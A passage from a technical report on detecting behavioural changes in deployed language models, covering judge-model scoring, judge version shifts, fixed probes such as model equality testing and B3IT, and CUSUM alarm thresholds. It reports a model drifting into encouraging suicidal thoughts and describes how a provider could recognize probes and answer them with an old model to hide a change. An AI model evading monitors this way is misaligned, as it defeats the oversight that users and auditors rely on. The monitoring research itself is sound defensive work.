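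Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for a model's whole character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as ghost or consultant, and subtracted the average activations for those roles from the average for the model's normal behavior. The models stayed close to normal when asked for code or practical instructions, but drifted away in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

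Lu and colleagues suggest using this score to monitor deployed models in real time, but they didn't test it on a change between model versions. Since users' messages strongly affect the score, a week with more emotional conversations could look like a change in the model.

A direction found in the old model may also no longer mean the same thing in a model with new weights. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) avoids this problem by running both versions' answers through one frozen model. After training on human-written answers, impoliteness rose by 2.4 standard deviations and apathy by 2.1. According to the paper, conclusions about the Assistant Axis depend on which frozen model is used. The paper also compares known versions and doesn't try to find an unknown change point.

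### The options compared

| Measure | Cost | Most sensitive to | Main blind spot | Tested for detecting change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, word choice, sentiment | Almost none | Changes in style | Harmful content in the usual style | Yes, on finished collections |
| Trained classifier | Low | The trait it learned | Other traits, unfamiliar text | Yes, between known versions |
| Refusal rate | Low | Stricter or looser limits | Tone of answers that comply | No test covered here |
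| Judge model | About $200 to $1,600 per million short calls | Any trait in its question | Traits that nobody asks about | Yes, on streams with a change point |
| Embeddings | Low | Subject and structure | Can't separate model from users | Yes, including a real update |
| Activations | Very low for the operator | Traits with a known direction | Unavailable to most outsiders | No, only for measuring |

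### What a judge's errors do to the delay

Suppose a judge flags 80 percent of flattering answers, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, which is its false positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

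If a judge catches 80 percent of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the rate it reports will rise less than the true rate. When 5 percent of answers are flattering, it flags 8.75 percent of all answers (4 percent correctly and 4.75 percent wrongly). When the true rate triples to 15 percent, it flags 16.25 percent (12 percent correctly and 4.25 percent wrongly), so the reported rate less than doubles.

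Each answer therefore provides less evidence of the change. The next table gives first-order estimates of the detection delay for a CUSUM set for the reported rates, with the usual threshold of 13.8.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Reported rates | Evidence per answer | Delay in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% → 15% | 0.070 | 200 |
| 80% | 0% | 4% → 12% | 0.055 | 250 |
| 100% | 5% | 9.75% → 19.25% | 0.041 | 340 |
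| 80% | 5% | 8.75% → 16.25% | 0.029 | 480 |
| 20% | 5% | 5.75% → 7.25% | 0.0019 | 7,200 |

The judge in our example makes detection take about 2.4 times as long. Its false positives slow detection more than its misses do, because ordinary answers are so common that wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them makes the real cases hard to pick out.

The last row is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring customer transactions in a live product recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present, and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A near-zero rate reported by such a judge is very weak evidence about the true rate.

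The company must estimate the baseline from the judge's scores. Human reviewers might find that 5 percent of answers are flattering, while the judge normally flags 8.75 percent. If the company used the reviewers' figure and set its CUSUM to detect a rise from 5 to 15 percent, it would get a false alarm every few thousand answers.

We can recover the true rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the observed rate, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Here, (16.25 − 5) / 0.75 gives the correct 15 percent. This helps the company judge how serious a shift is, but it doesn't speed up detection, because the division enlarges the random variation as much as the shift.

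The correction also requires human labels. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent approves 30 percent of answers. Estimating the true rate to within about 5 percentage points takes around 200 labeled answers, however many answers the judge has scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and that reusing the labels for another model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on it. That assumption could fail for a new version that flatters more subtly, which is when the company needs the correction.

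### When the judge itself changes

Updating the judge can make the model's behavior appear to shift when it hasn't. If the judge's false positive rate rose from 5 to 10 percent while the share of flattering answers stayed at 5 percent, the reported rate would jump from 8.75 to 13.5 percent. Correcting it with the old error rates would give an estimate of 11.3 percent instead of 5.

An LLM judge's scores often shift when the model is replaced by a newer version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of successive versions. The scores shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two years could have mistaken the 133-point shift for a decline in its students' writing. Adjusting the scores with essays that people had graded reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

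A new judge can also fail in ways that an average score hides. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) gave the same machine learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open models. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma seemed stricter on specially chosen proposals, but the difference was much smaller on an ordinary sample and could have been chance. The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific justification for each one. A change like Mistral's would probably set off a monitor's alarm at first. If the company responded only by estimating a new baseline, the monitor would then detect almost no changes in behavior, because the scores would barely vary.

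Recalibration can correct a judge that has become uniformly more lenient. If the new version ranks answers differently, the company has to rescore the old answers. A judge that gives every answer the same score is useless for that task, although Zhang and Yang found that rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores. They estimate that about 200 calls on well-chosen examples are enough to tell which of these problems a new judge has.

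To detect an unannounced update, a company can regularly have the judge score the same texts. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

Li turns this idea into a continuous test. Before monitoring starts, people label 200 texts, called anchors. After every five live answers, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The anchors and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap. If the main monitor raises an alarm, the company waits a set time to see whether the anchor test raises one too. If it does, the method attributes the main monitor's alarm to a change in the judge.

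Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with the change occurring after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. By then, the judge had scored only about 100 anchors. On a second dataset of summaries, the test detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated on a moving window of anchor scores, raised false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged chatbot streams.

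The new Gemini judge was more lenient, so it couldn't have triggered a main monitor that looked only for falling quality. Li therefore also tried a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered the scores of good answers. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, including 60 in which the chatbot had also become worse. In another experiment, Li used 50 anchors and had the judge score one for every 20 answers. The main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test, and the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the chatbot.

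A company can largely avoid the problem by storing an open model's weights and running the judge itself. Paying another company for a fixed version is less reliable. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable midway through the study because its provider had classed it as outdated.

### When users ask different questions

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether flattery increased because the model changed or because the mix of requests did. Huang and colleagues give an example when they compare Claude 3 Opus with a sample drawn mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model strongly resisted the user's values, a category that includes refusals.

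| Conversations | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted three times as often as the other model overall, but less often in both of the tasks the researchers matched. Creative writing, where both models resisted often, was one of the most common uses of Opus. That can't explain the whole difference, since Opus must have resisted more than 9.5 percent of the time in some other tasks. Still, for a monitor, the overall rate alone would have been a poor measure of how the two models treat similar requests.

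One remedy is to weight the answers so that each topic counts as much as it did in the baseline. In the earlier example, a rise in requests unrelated to work, from 53 to 73 percent, raised the flattery rate from 20.6 to 24.6 percent. If each work answer now counts 0.47/0.27 = 1.74 times and each other answer 0.53/0.73 = 0.73 times, the weighted rate remains at 20.6 percent. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so 100 weighted answers give only about as much precision as 83 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for a topic that was absent from the baseline, or for changes within a topic, such as a move from casual to distressing personal conversations.

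Another remedy is to run a separate detector for each topic, which also catches a shift in a single topic faster. Suppose flattery rises from 5 to 15 percent in one of six equally common topics. The overall rate rises only to 6.7 percent, and a CUSUM on all conversations would need about 5,200 conversations to detect the change. A CUSUM on the affected topic needs about 200 conversations on that topic, or about 1,200 across all topics. The six detectors can keep the original threshold because each receives only a sixth of the traffic. In Li's experiments, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while a monitor that separated the topics sometimes did. The combined detector is faster if every topic shifts at once, so it makes sense to run both.

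The most direct way to compare the two versions after an update is to keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old one. Both groups start with the same mix of requests, including requests on new topics. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had this design but didn't measure flattery. If 5 percent of conversations use the old version, the company needs about five times as many conversations in total to measure the difference as precisely as it could with an even split.

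This comparison works only for changes the company knows it is making. A faulty server or safety filter that both versions share would affect both groups alike. The groups can also become less alike if users adapt to the answers they get, as Xie warns. Scoring only the answer to each user's first message after the update avoids most of this effect.

### The limits that privacy sets

All these remedies require details of private conversations. In Huang and colleagues' study, Claude models, not people, read the 308,210 conversations. The models extracted the values and left out private information, and the system discarded any feature found in only one or a few conversations. A monitor that discards such rare features could miss the first signs of a new fault, which may appear in only a few conversations.

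The researchers received only totals for groups of conversations, and by default they could relate only two attributes at a time. To study users' values, Claude's values and Claude's type of response together, they had to collect a second sample of 1.5 million conversations. A company would also need to relate three attributes to compare flattery by topic and model version. Its software could score each conversation for flattery as it arrives and keep only the score, topic, version and date, though even these might identify someone in a very small group.

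Privacy also makes it harder to check the judge. Huang and colleagues' reviewers could read only conversations that users had submitted as feedback. People may be more likely to submit unusually good or bad answers, so a judge's error rates on submitted conversations may differ from its error rates on ordinary ones.

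## Can repeated test questions reveal a change sooner?

Sending a model the same short questions every hour can reveal a change in its weights within about a day, often for less than a dollar a year. But the answers rarely show whether the model's tone or values have changed, and many faults in the product around the model never affect the answers.

A probe is a fixed test question that we send to a model repeatedly. Because the question stays the same, a new pattern of answers must come from the model or the systems that serve it, not from new users or new topics. Richter and colleagues' paired test relies on the same principle. Probes also suit outsiders, who have no logs of real conversations.

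### An early comparison of ChatGPT versions

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Some results changed greatly. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of opinion survey questions in March and 22.1 percent in June. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent, and its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent.

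Part of the apparent decline came from the format of the answers, because GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to return only code. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed to run. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 52 percent of the March programs and 70 percent of the June programs were correct.

The prime-number questions were also misleading. Every number in the study's first version was prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was very good at the task. The revised study uses equal numbers of primes and composites,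 and the March version still scores much higher. But most of its composites were easy, with a factor such as 2, 3 or 5, while the critique had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

The critique distinguishes a model's capabilities, which it acquires in its long initial training, from its behavior, which cheaper later training can alter at any time. The probes clearly showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but they were much weaker evidence that it had lost an ability.

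GPT-3.5's opinions differed between March and June on 27 percent of the survey questions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, the answers differed on only 2.8 percent of questions for March and 7 percent for June, so chance could not explain the shift.

This comparison of two known versions did not measure how quickly a monitor would notice an unannounced change. Repeating large tests every few hours is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

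### Comparing samples of answers

Model equality testing needs no correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed it to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.
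2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the service today.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token or character.
4. The program calculates the distance between the two sets:

distance = (average match between two old answers) + (average match between two new answers) − 2 × (average match between an old and a new answer)

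5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the sets differ.

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers at 14, and an old and a new answer at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

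In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered open models by storing their weights at lower precision or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the models' output. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. It also detected changes unrelated to the prompts. After Llama 3 was briefly trained on computer code, the test found a difference in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs in more than half of the trials.

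In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, which are addresses where companies serve a particular model. All of them offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than $1. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it because the test covers only the prompts in the sample, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns in a study of resold models.

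A single audit has no meaningful detection delay, but repeating it turns it into a monitor. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 very short requests at each check and converts the answers to embeddings. The system compares each new batch with the first one and adds up the evidence with the betting methods described earlier.

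Leshin and colleagues tried this on models they ran themselves, checking every hour. The monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Each change came after only a few checks of the unchanged model, so the trials provide little evidence of how often the monitor would raise a false alarm over a year.

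### Watching the probabilities of a single token

A written answer shows only which tokens the model picked. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and these values can change even when the picked token stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues developed log probability tracking, which uses these values to get much more information from each request.

The tester sends the model the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probability of each possible token. The tester repeats this several times because the probabilities fluctuate a little. For each token, the tester takes the difference between the average log probability before the suspected change and the average after it. The test statistic is the average absolute value of these differences across tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large the statistic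 would be by chance.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because training usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the next-token probabilities after almost any prompt. The longest prompt Chauvin and colleagues tried, 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, they altered five small open models in 290 ways, ranging from a single training step to removing most of the weights. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test gives a higher value to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and could usually detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the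 weights much less.

The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23 percent of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. A provider can also make the requests more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API did not.

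### Border inputs

Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, needs only the first token of each answer. Chauvin and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. It depends on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a number called a logit. If only two tokens are in contention, and the leader's logit is higher by a gap g, the leader's probability at temperature T is

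p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Dividing by a low temperature T magnifies the gap. The table shows how the leader's probability shifts when a small change to the model widens the gap by 0.01.

| Temperature | Near-tie: gap goes from 0 to 0.01 | Clear leader: gap goes from 2 to 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → more than 99.9% | 100% → 100% |

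At a temperature of 1, detecting either change would take a huge number of answers. At 0.001, the prompt that used to produce two tokens equally often now produces only one, while the prompt with one clearly most likely token still shows no change in its output.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure the evidence in each answer by a squared signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens reduces to p(1 − p)d²/T², where d is how far the change moves the gap. As T approaches zero, the evidence grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, but it disappears if one token clearly leads, because p(1 − p) then shrinks faster than T².

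Exact ties between logits should be almost impossible in theory, but they are common in practice because computers round the values. Small fluctuations in the serving hardware then determine which tied token the model picks, even at a temperature of zero. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin notes that many services behave differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, but doesn't know why.

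A tester can find border inputs without special access by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. The tester then picks five of these prompts and collects 50 answers to each to record the usual mix. Every later check sends the five prompts three times each and measures how far the new mix is from the recorded one.

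Each check needs several prompts because three answers from one prompt are too few to reliably show a change. Even if the model hasn't changed, a border input with two equally likely tokens will give the same token three times in a row in one check out of four. All five prompts will do so by chance in about one check in 1,000. With hourly checks, that would still happen about nine times a year, so one such check shouldn't set off an alarm.

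On a benchmark of nine small altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing cost $67 a year and reached 0.88, even after the researchers tuned it for low temperature. The next table gives the published results for the standard versions. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The B3IT figures come from a later, larger set of altered models, so small differences in AUC mean little.

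| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra exam | Share of correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of whole answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | First token after near-ties | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76 percent of the endpoints. The share rose to 78 percent when they allowed some models to reason first. On two endpoints, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced. They also excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which left out many of the most capable models.

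Border inputs found on one model are no more likely than chance to work on another, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a real change. Leshin and colleagues, by contrast, can use the same prompts for every model.

### What the probes found in live services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, so the signal from a sudden change would peak about a day later. They counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the published weights to guarantee stability. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

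With B3IT, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, which guards against chance differences but delays confirmation. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Two others may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model.

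Most of the suspected changes remain unexplained. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, the providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without a list of the real changes, nobody can work out how many alarms were false or how many changes the probes missed.

A provider confirmed one of the changes that Leshin and colleagues detected. Their monitor raised an alarm about Parasail in December 2025, and the company said it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. They also monitored Kimi K2 as served by several companies. The monitor found no change in the version served by its creator, Moonshot, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's version set off an alarm. A change detector is almost useless on an endpoint that unstable, because it has no steady baseline for comparison.

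### What probes can't show

Parasail's users may never have noticed the new hardware. A probe sensitive enough to detect one step of training will also respond to harmless changes in software. In one of the log probability records, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens.

Serving systems also vary all the time. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of the labels that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months, each of six model names returned between 37 and 223 different labels, even though four referred to fixed, dated versions. A monitor that treated every new label as a change would therefore raise alarms constantly.

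Whether an alarm is false can depend on what the tester wants to know. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to models without altering their weights, and model equality testing reported a different model 67 percent of the time. The paper's alternative test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. This test gave the wrong verdict only 7 percent of the time and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It is better for checking which weights a company is serving. But a monitor of tone or values should detect system prompt edits too, because such edits caused some of Grok's worst behavior.

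The size of a difference also does not show how much it matters. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their scores differed on a programming test. The link with flattery or political bias could be weaker still, since a new first token after the letter "x" is not evidence of a change in either.

Short probes also miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API and appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a one-token question to the API could not have revealed it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the public chatbot runs the version they are probing through the API. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies offering both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

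Faults that affect few requests are almost as hard to catch. In August 2025, Anthropic began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A daily B3IT check of 15 requests would have had about an 11 percent chance of including at least one of them, and one unusual answer among 15 would not have raised an alarm.

Finally, a provider that wants to hide a change could recognize the probes and answer them with the old model. Thousands of requests for the letter "x" are easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to avoid such patterns, and Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading probes across accounts and locations so that they resemble ordinary traffic. If the provider has learned to predict the tester's questions, neither precaution can prove which model is answering. Proof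 would require the provider's help, for example through secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it.

### What to do after an alarm

A probe alarm justifies a closer look at the model, but not a claim that the model has become worse. The company that runs the model should first check its release record. If it has just deployed new weights, it learns nothing new from the alarm. An alarm on a day with no planned change is far more useful, because it may point to a faulty server or an unauthorized edit.

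An outsider can repeat the test questions from another account, check the provider's change notices and, for an open model, compare answers to the same questions across several hosts. If the answers have changed on only one host, the cause is probably how that host serves the model.

The next step is to test the traits that matter by asking questions designed to invite flattery, refusals or political opinions and having a judge model score the answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at particular risks could uncover declines that an overall score missed. The old version may be gone by the time of the alarm, so it is worth collecting a few hundred answers to these questions when the probes begin.

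Abraham and Bucknall propose rules with a similar distinction. A company would have to update its public documentation if its model's answers to a large set of fixed prompts drifted past a threshold. It would have to run a full new safety evaluation only if the model's abilities had shifted substantially, its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions had changed significantly, or it had gained a dangerous ability. They also want legal protection for researchers who run such tests in good faith.

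The monitor needs a new baseline after a real change, or it will keep raising the same alarm. Leshin and colleagues' system automatically makes the latest answers the new baseline. This is convenient after a hardware change, but if the new version of the model flatters users, the monitor will treat flattery as normal and could raise its next alarm when the company fixes the problem.

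## How should false alarms be traded against delay?

A company that scores many answers can make chance false alarms very rare while adding almost no delay to detection. Most of the practical work goes into two other problems: detection is much slower when a shift affects only part of the traffic, and harmless changes in usage can set off alarms at any threshold.

### From run length to hours and dollars

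At 1,000 scored answers a minute, an average run length of one million means a false alarm about every 17 hours. To get only one a year, the company needs an average run length of about 526 million, which raises the CUSUM threshold from 13.8 to 20.1. By the first-order formula, the delay in detecting a rise in flattery from 5 to 15 percent then grows from about 200 answers to about 290, or from 12 seconds to 17.

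The extra delay is so small because each new answer multiplies the odds in favor of a change. After the shift, a typical answer raises those odds by about 7 percent, so each tenfold increase in the average run length adds the same delay, about 33 answers. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, confirm the pattern in simulations of a shift of half a standard deviation, where the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, by about 18 observations for each tenfold increase.

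A simple cost model helps to choose the run length. Let c be the cost of investigating a false alarm, H the harm per hour of an undetected shift, s the number of real shifts a year, r the number of answers scored per hour, A the average run length and D the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A year has 8,760 hours, so

yearly cost ≈ c × 8,760r / A + s × H × ln(A) / (D × r)

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the harm done before detection. The total is lowest when

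yearly cost of false alarms = s × H / (D × r)

The right side is the harm that the year's shifts do during the 1/D answers it takes to collect one unit of evidence. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000 and two shifts happen a year. Suppose also that a rise in flattery to 15 percent does $10,000 of harm an hour, and a rise to 6 percent does $1,000.

| Answers scored | Rise in flattery | Time per unit of evidence | Best rate of false alarms |
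|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a minute | 5% → 15% | 0.9 seconds | One in 420 years |
| 1,000 a minute | 5% → 6% | 1 minute | One in 60 years |
| 1,000 a day | 5% → 15% | 20 minutes | 3 a year |
| 1,000 a day | 5% → 6% | 1 day | 24 a year |

The dollar amounts are invented, and the formula is rough in the last row, where the delay is almost as long as the time between false alarms. But the rows differ so much that the contrast would hold under quite different assumptions. A company with plenty of data has no reason to accept frequent false alarms, while an outsider limited to 1,000 questions a day may have to accept a couple a month to catch small shifts in time.

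The model also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative for cases where a change sets off a chain of further events, so that each additional observation of delay does more harm than the last. The best detector is then a CUSUM that adds a small constant to its total at every observation, which makes it quicker to raise an alarm.

At the prices Li gives for judge models, scoring 526 million short answers a year would also cost between about $100,000 and $820,000. Scoring 10 answers a minute would cost a hundredth as much. With one false alarm a year, the detector would still catch the rise to 15 percent after about 220 answers, or 22 minutes. By the figures above, the extra delay would do about $3,700 of harm per shift, so the company would save money by scoring less.

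### Shifts that affect only part of the traffic

These delays apply when a fault affects every conversation. If a fault triples the rate of flattery in only 16 percent of traffic, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected in its worst hour, the overall rate rises from 5 to 6.6 percent. A detector set for that rise, with one false alarm a year, needs about 8,200 answers to detect it, instead of 290.

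The evidence per answer is roughly proportional to the square of the share of requests affected, so halving that share makes detection take about four times as long. The routing fault affected 0.8 percent of requests when it began. A fault of that size would raise the overall flattery rate from 5 to 5.04 percent if it doubled flattery in the affected answers, or to 5.08 percent if it tripled it. Even at 5.08 percent, the detector would need about 3 million answers, or 50 hours at 1,000 answers a minute.

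Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a model's average performance can hide a decline for one group of patients. They write about models that predict diagnoses and risks, but a chatbot's average can also hide a fault on one server.

Giving each segment of traffic its own CUSUM recovers most of the lost speed, as it does for topics. But a thorough monitor will have overlapping streams, so it needs higher thresholds. The same answer may count toward a topic, a language, a server and an app version, and receive scores for several traits. In the worst case, a thousand streams all receive every answer and raise a thousand times as many false alarms as one stream would. Adding ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to each threshold is enough to offset this increase.

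With the higher threshold, a detector that monitors only the affected segment needs about 380 answers from it. If the segment is 16 percent of traffic, those arrive within about 2,400 answers overall, while a detector on the combined stream needs 8,200. If the segment is 0.8 percent of traffic, monitoring it separately cuts detection time from 50 hours to 48 minutes.

The gain depends on how well the segments separate affected conversations from unaffected ones. Dividing conversations by topic would have done little to expose Anthropic's routing fault, because the fault depended on which server handled a request. The company therefore needs to record technical details with each score, such as the server, chip type, software version and whether the session had been idle.

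### Combining many streams

The simplest rule for many streams is to raise an alarm when any one CUSUM crosses its threshold. This works well for a fault confined to one segment. But if an edited system prompt makes the model slightly more flattering everywhere, the change may not stand out in any one stream. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes another rule, which raises an alarm when the sum of the CUSUMs crosses a threshold. The sum combines weak evidence from many streams, but it also includes random fluctuations from streams where nothing has changed. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) offers a compromise that assumes the change affects a certain fraction of the streams.

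Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams with an average run length of about 1,000. The change affected 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams but always provided the same total evidence. Methods designed for a few affected streams were fastest when only one changed. As more streams were affected, they lost that advantage, and a method that pools its estimates across streams did increasingly well.

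Identifying which streams have changed takes more evidence than detecting that at least one has. The average run length doesn't measure how many of the named streams are correct. If nothing has changed and the company waits for the first alarm, every stream it names is wrong. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) therefore limits the expected share of wrongly named streams in proportion to the expected monitoring time. With a limit of 10 percent per year, a company that acts after six months on average can expect at most 5 percent of the streams it names to be wrong.

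Their method gives each stream an e-detector. Suppose that with only one stream, the e-detector's total must reach A to raise an alarm. With a thousand streams, the total must reach 1,000 × A if only one stream changes, which again adds 6.9 on a natural logarithmic scale. If 100 streams change together, each total must reach only 10 × A, so a widespread fault is easier to trace.

If judging every stream at once is too expensive, the company can judge one at a time, using a rule described by Halme and Koivunen. The company follows a stream until its CUSUM raises an alarm, but moves on to the next stream if the CUSUM returns to zero first. This concentrates the judging on streams that currently look suspicious, and it is close to optimal when false alarms must be very rare.

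### Linked answers and daily cycles

The thresholds above assume that answers are independent, but answers in the same conversation usually aren't. If two conversations with ten flattering answers each arrived together, they would add 22 to the CUSUM and cause an alarm at the threshold meant to allow one false alarm a year.

When scoring only one answer per conversation would waste too much data, an analyst can remove the part of each score that earlier scores predict. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) describes this as the usual practice when discussing data from aluminum smelting. The analyst can instead keep the dependence between scores and adjust the threshold to account for it, as *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does with a block bootstrap. The analyst cuts a past stream into blocks of consecutive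 scores, joins randomly chosen blocks into long artificial streams, and adjusts the threshold until false alarms on those streams are as rare as intended.

Daily and weekly cycles are harder to handle because they actually change the distribution of scores. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work and careers were the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy became more common late at night. Programming was more common than games on weekdays but less common than games on weekends.

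The model described earlier flatters in 10 percent of its answers to work requests and 30 percent of its answers to others. If other requests make up half of the traffic in the afternoon and 80 percent at night, the flattery rate rises from 20 to 26 percent every night. A CUSUM set for that rise would raise an alarm within about two minutes. Making chance false alarms a million times rarer would delay the nightly alarm by only 80 seconds. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between chance false alarms, for harmless shifts as well as real ones, no practical threshold can prevent the nightly alarms.

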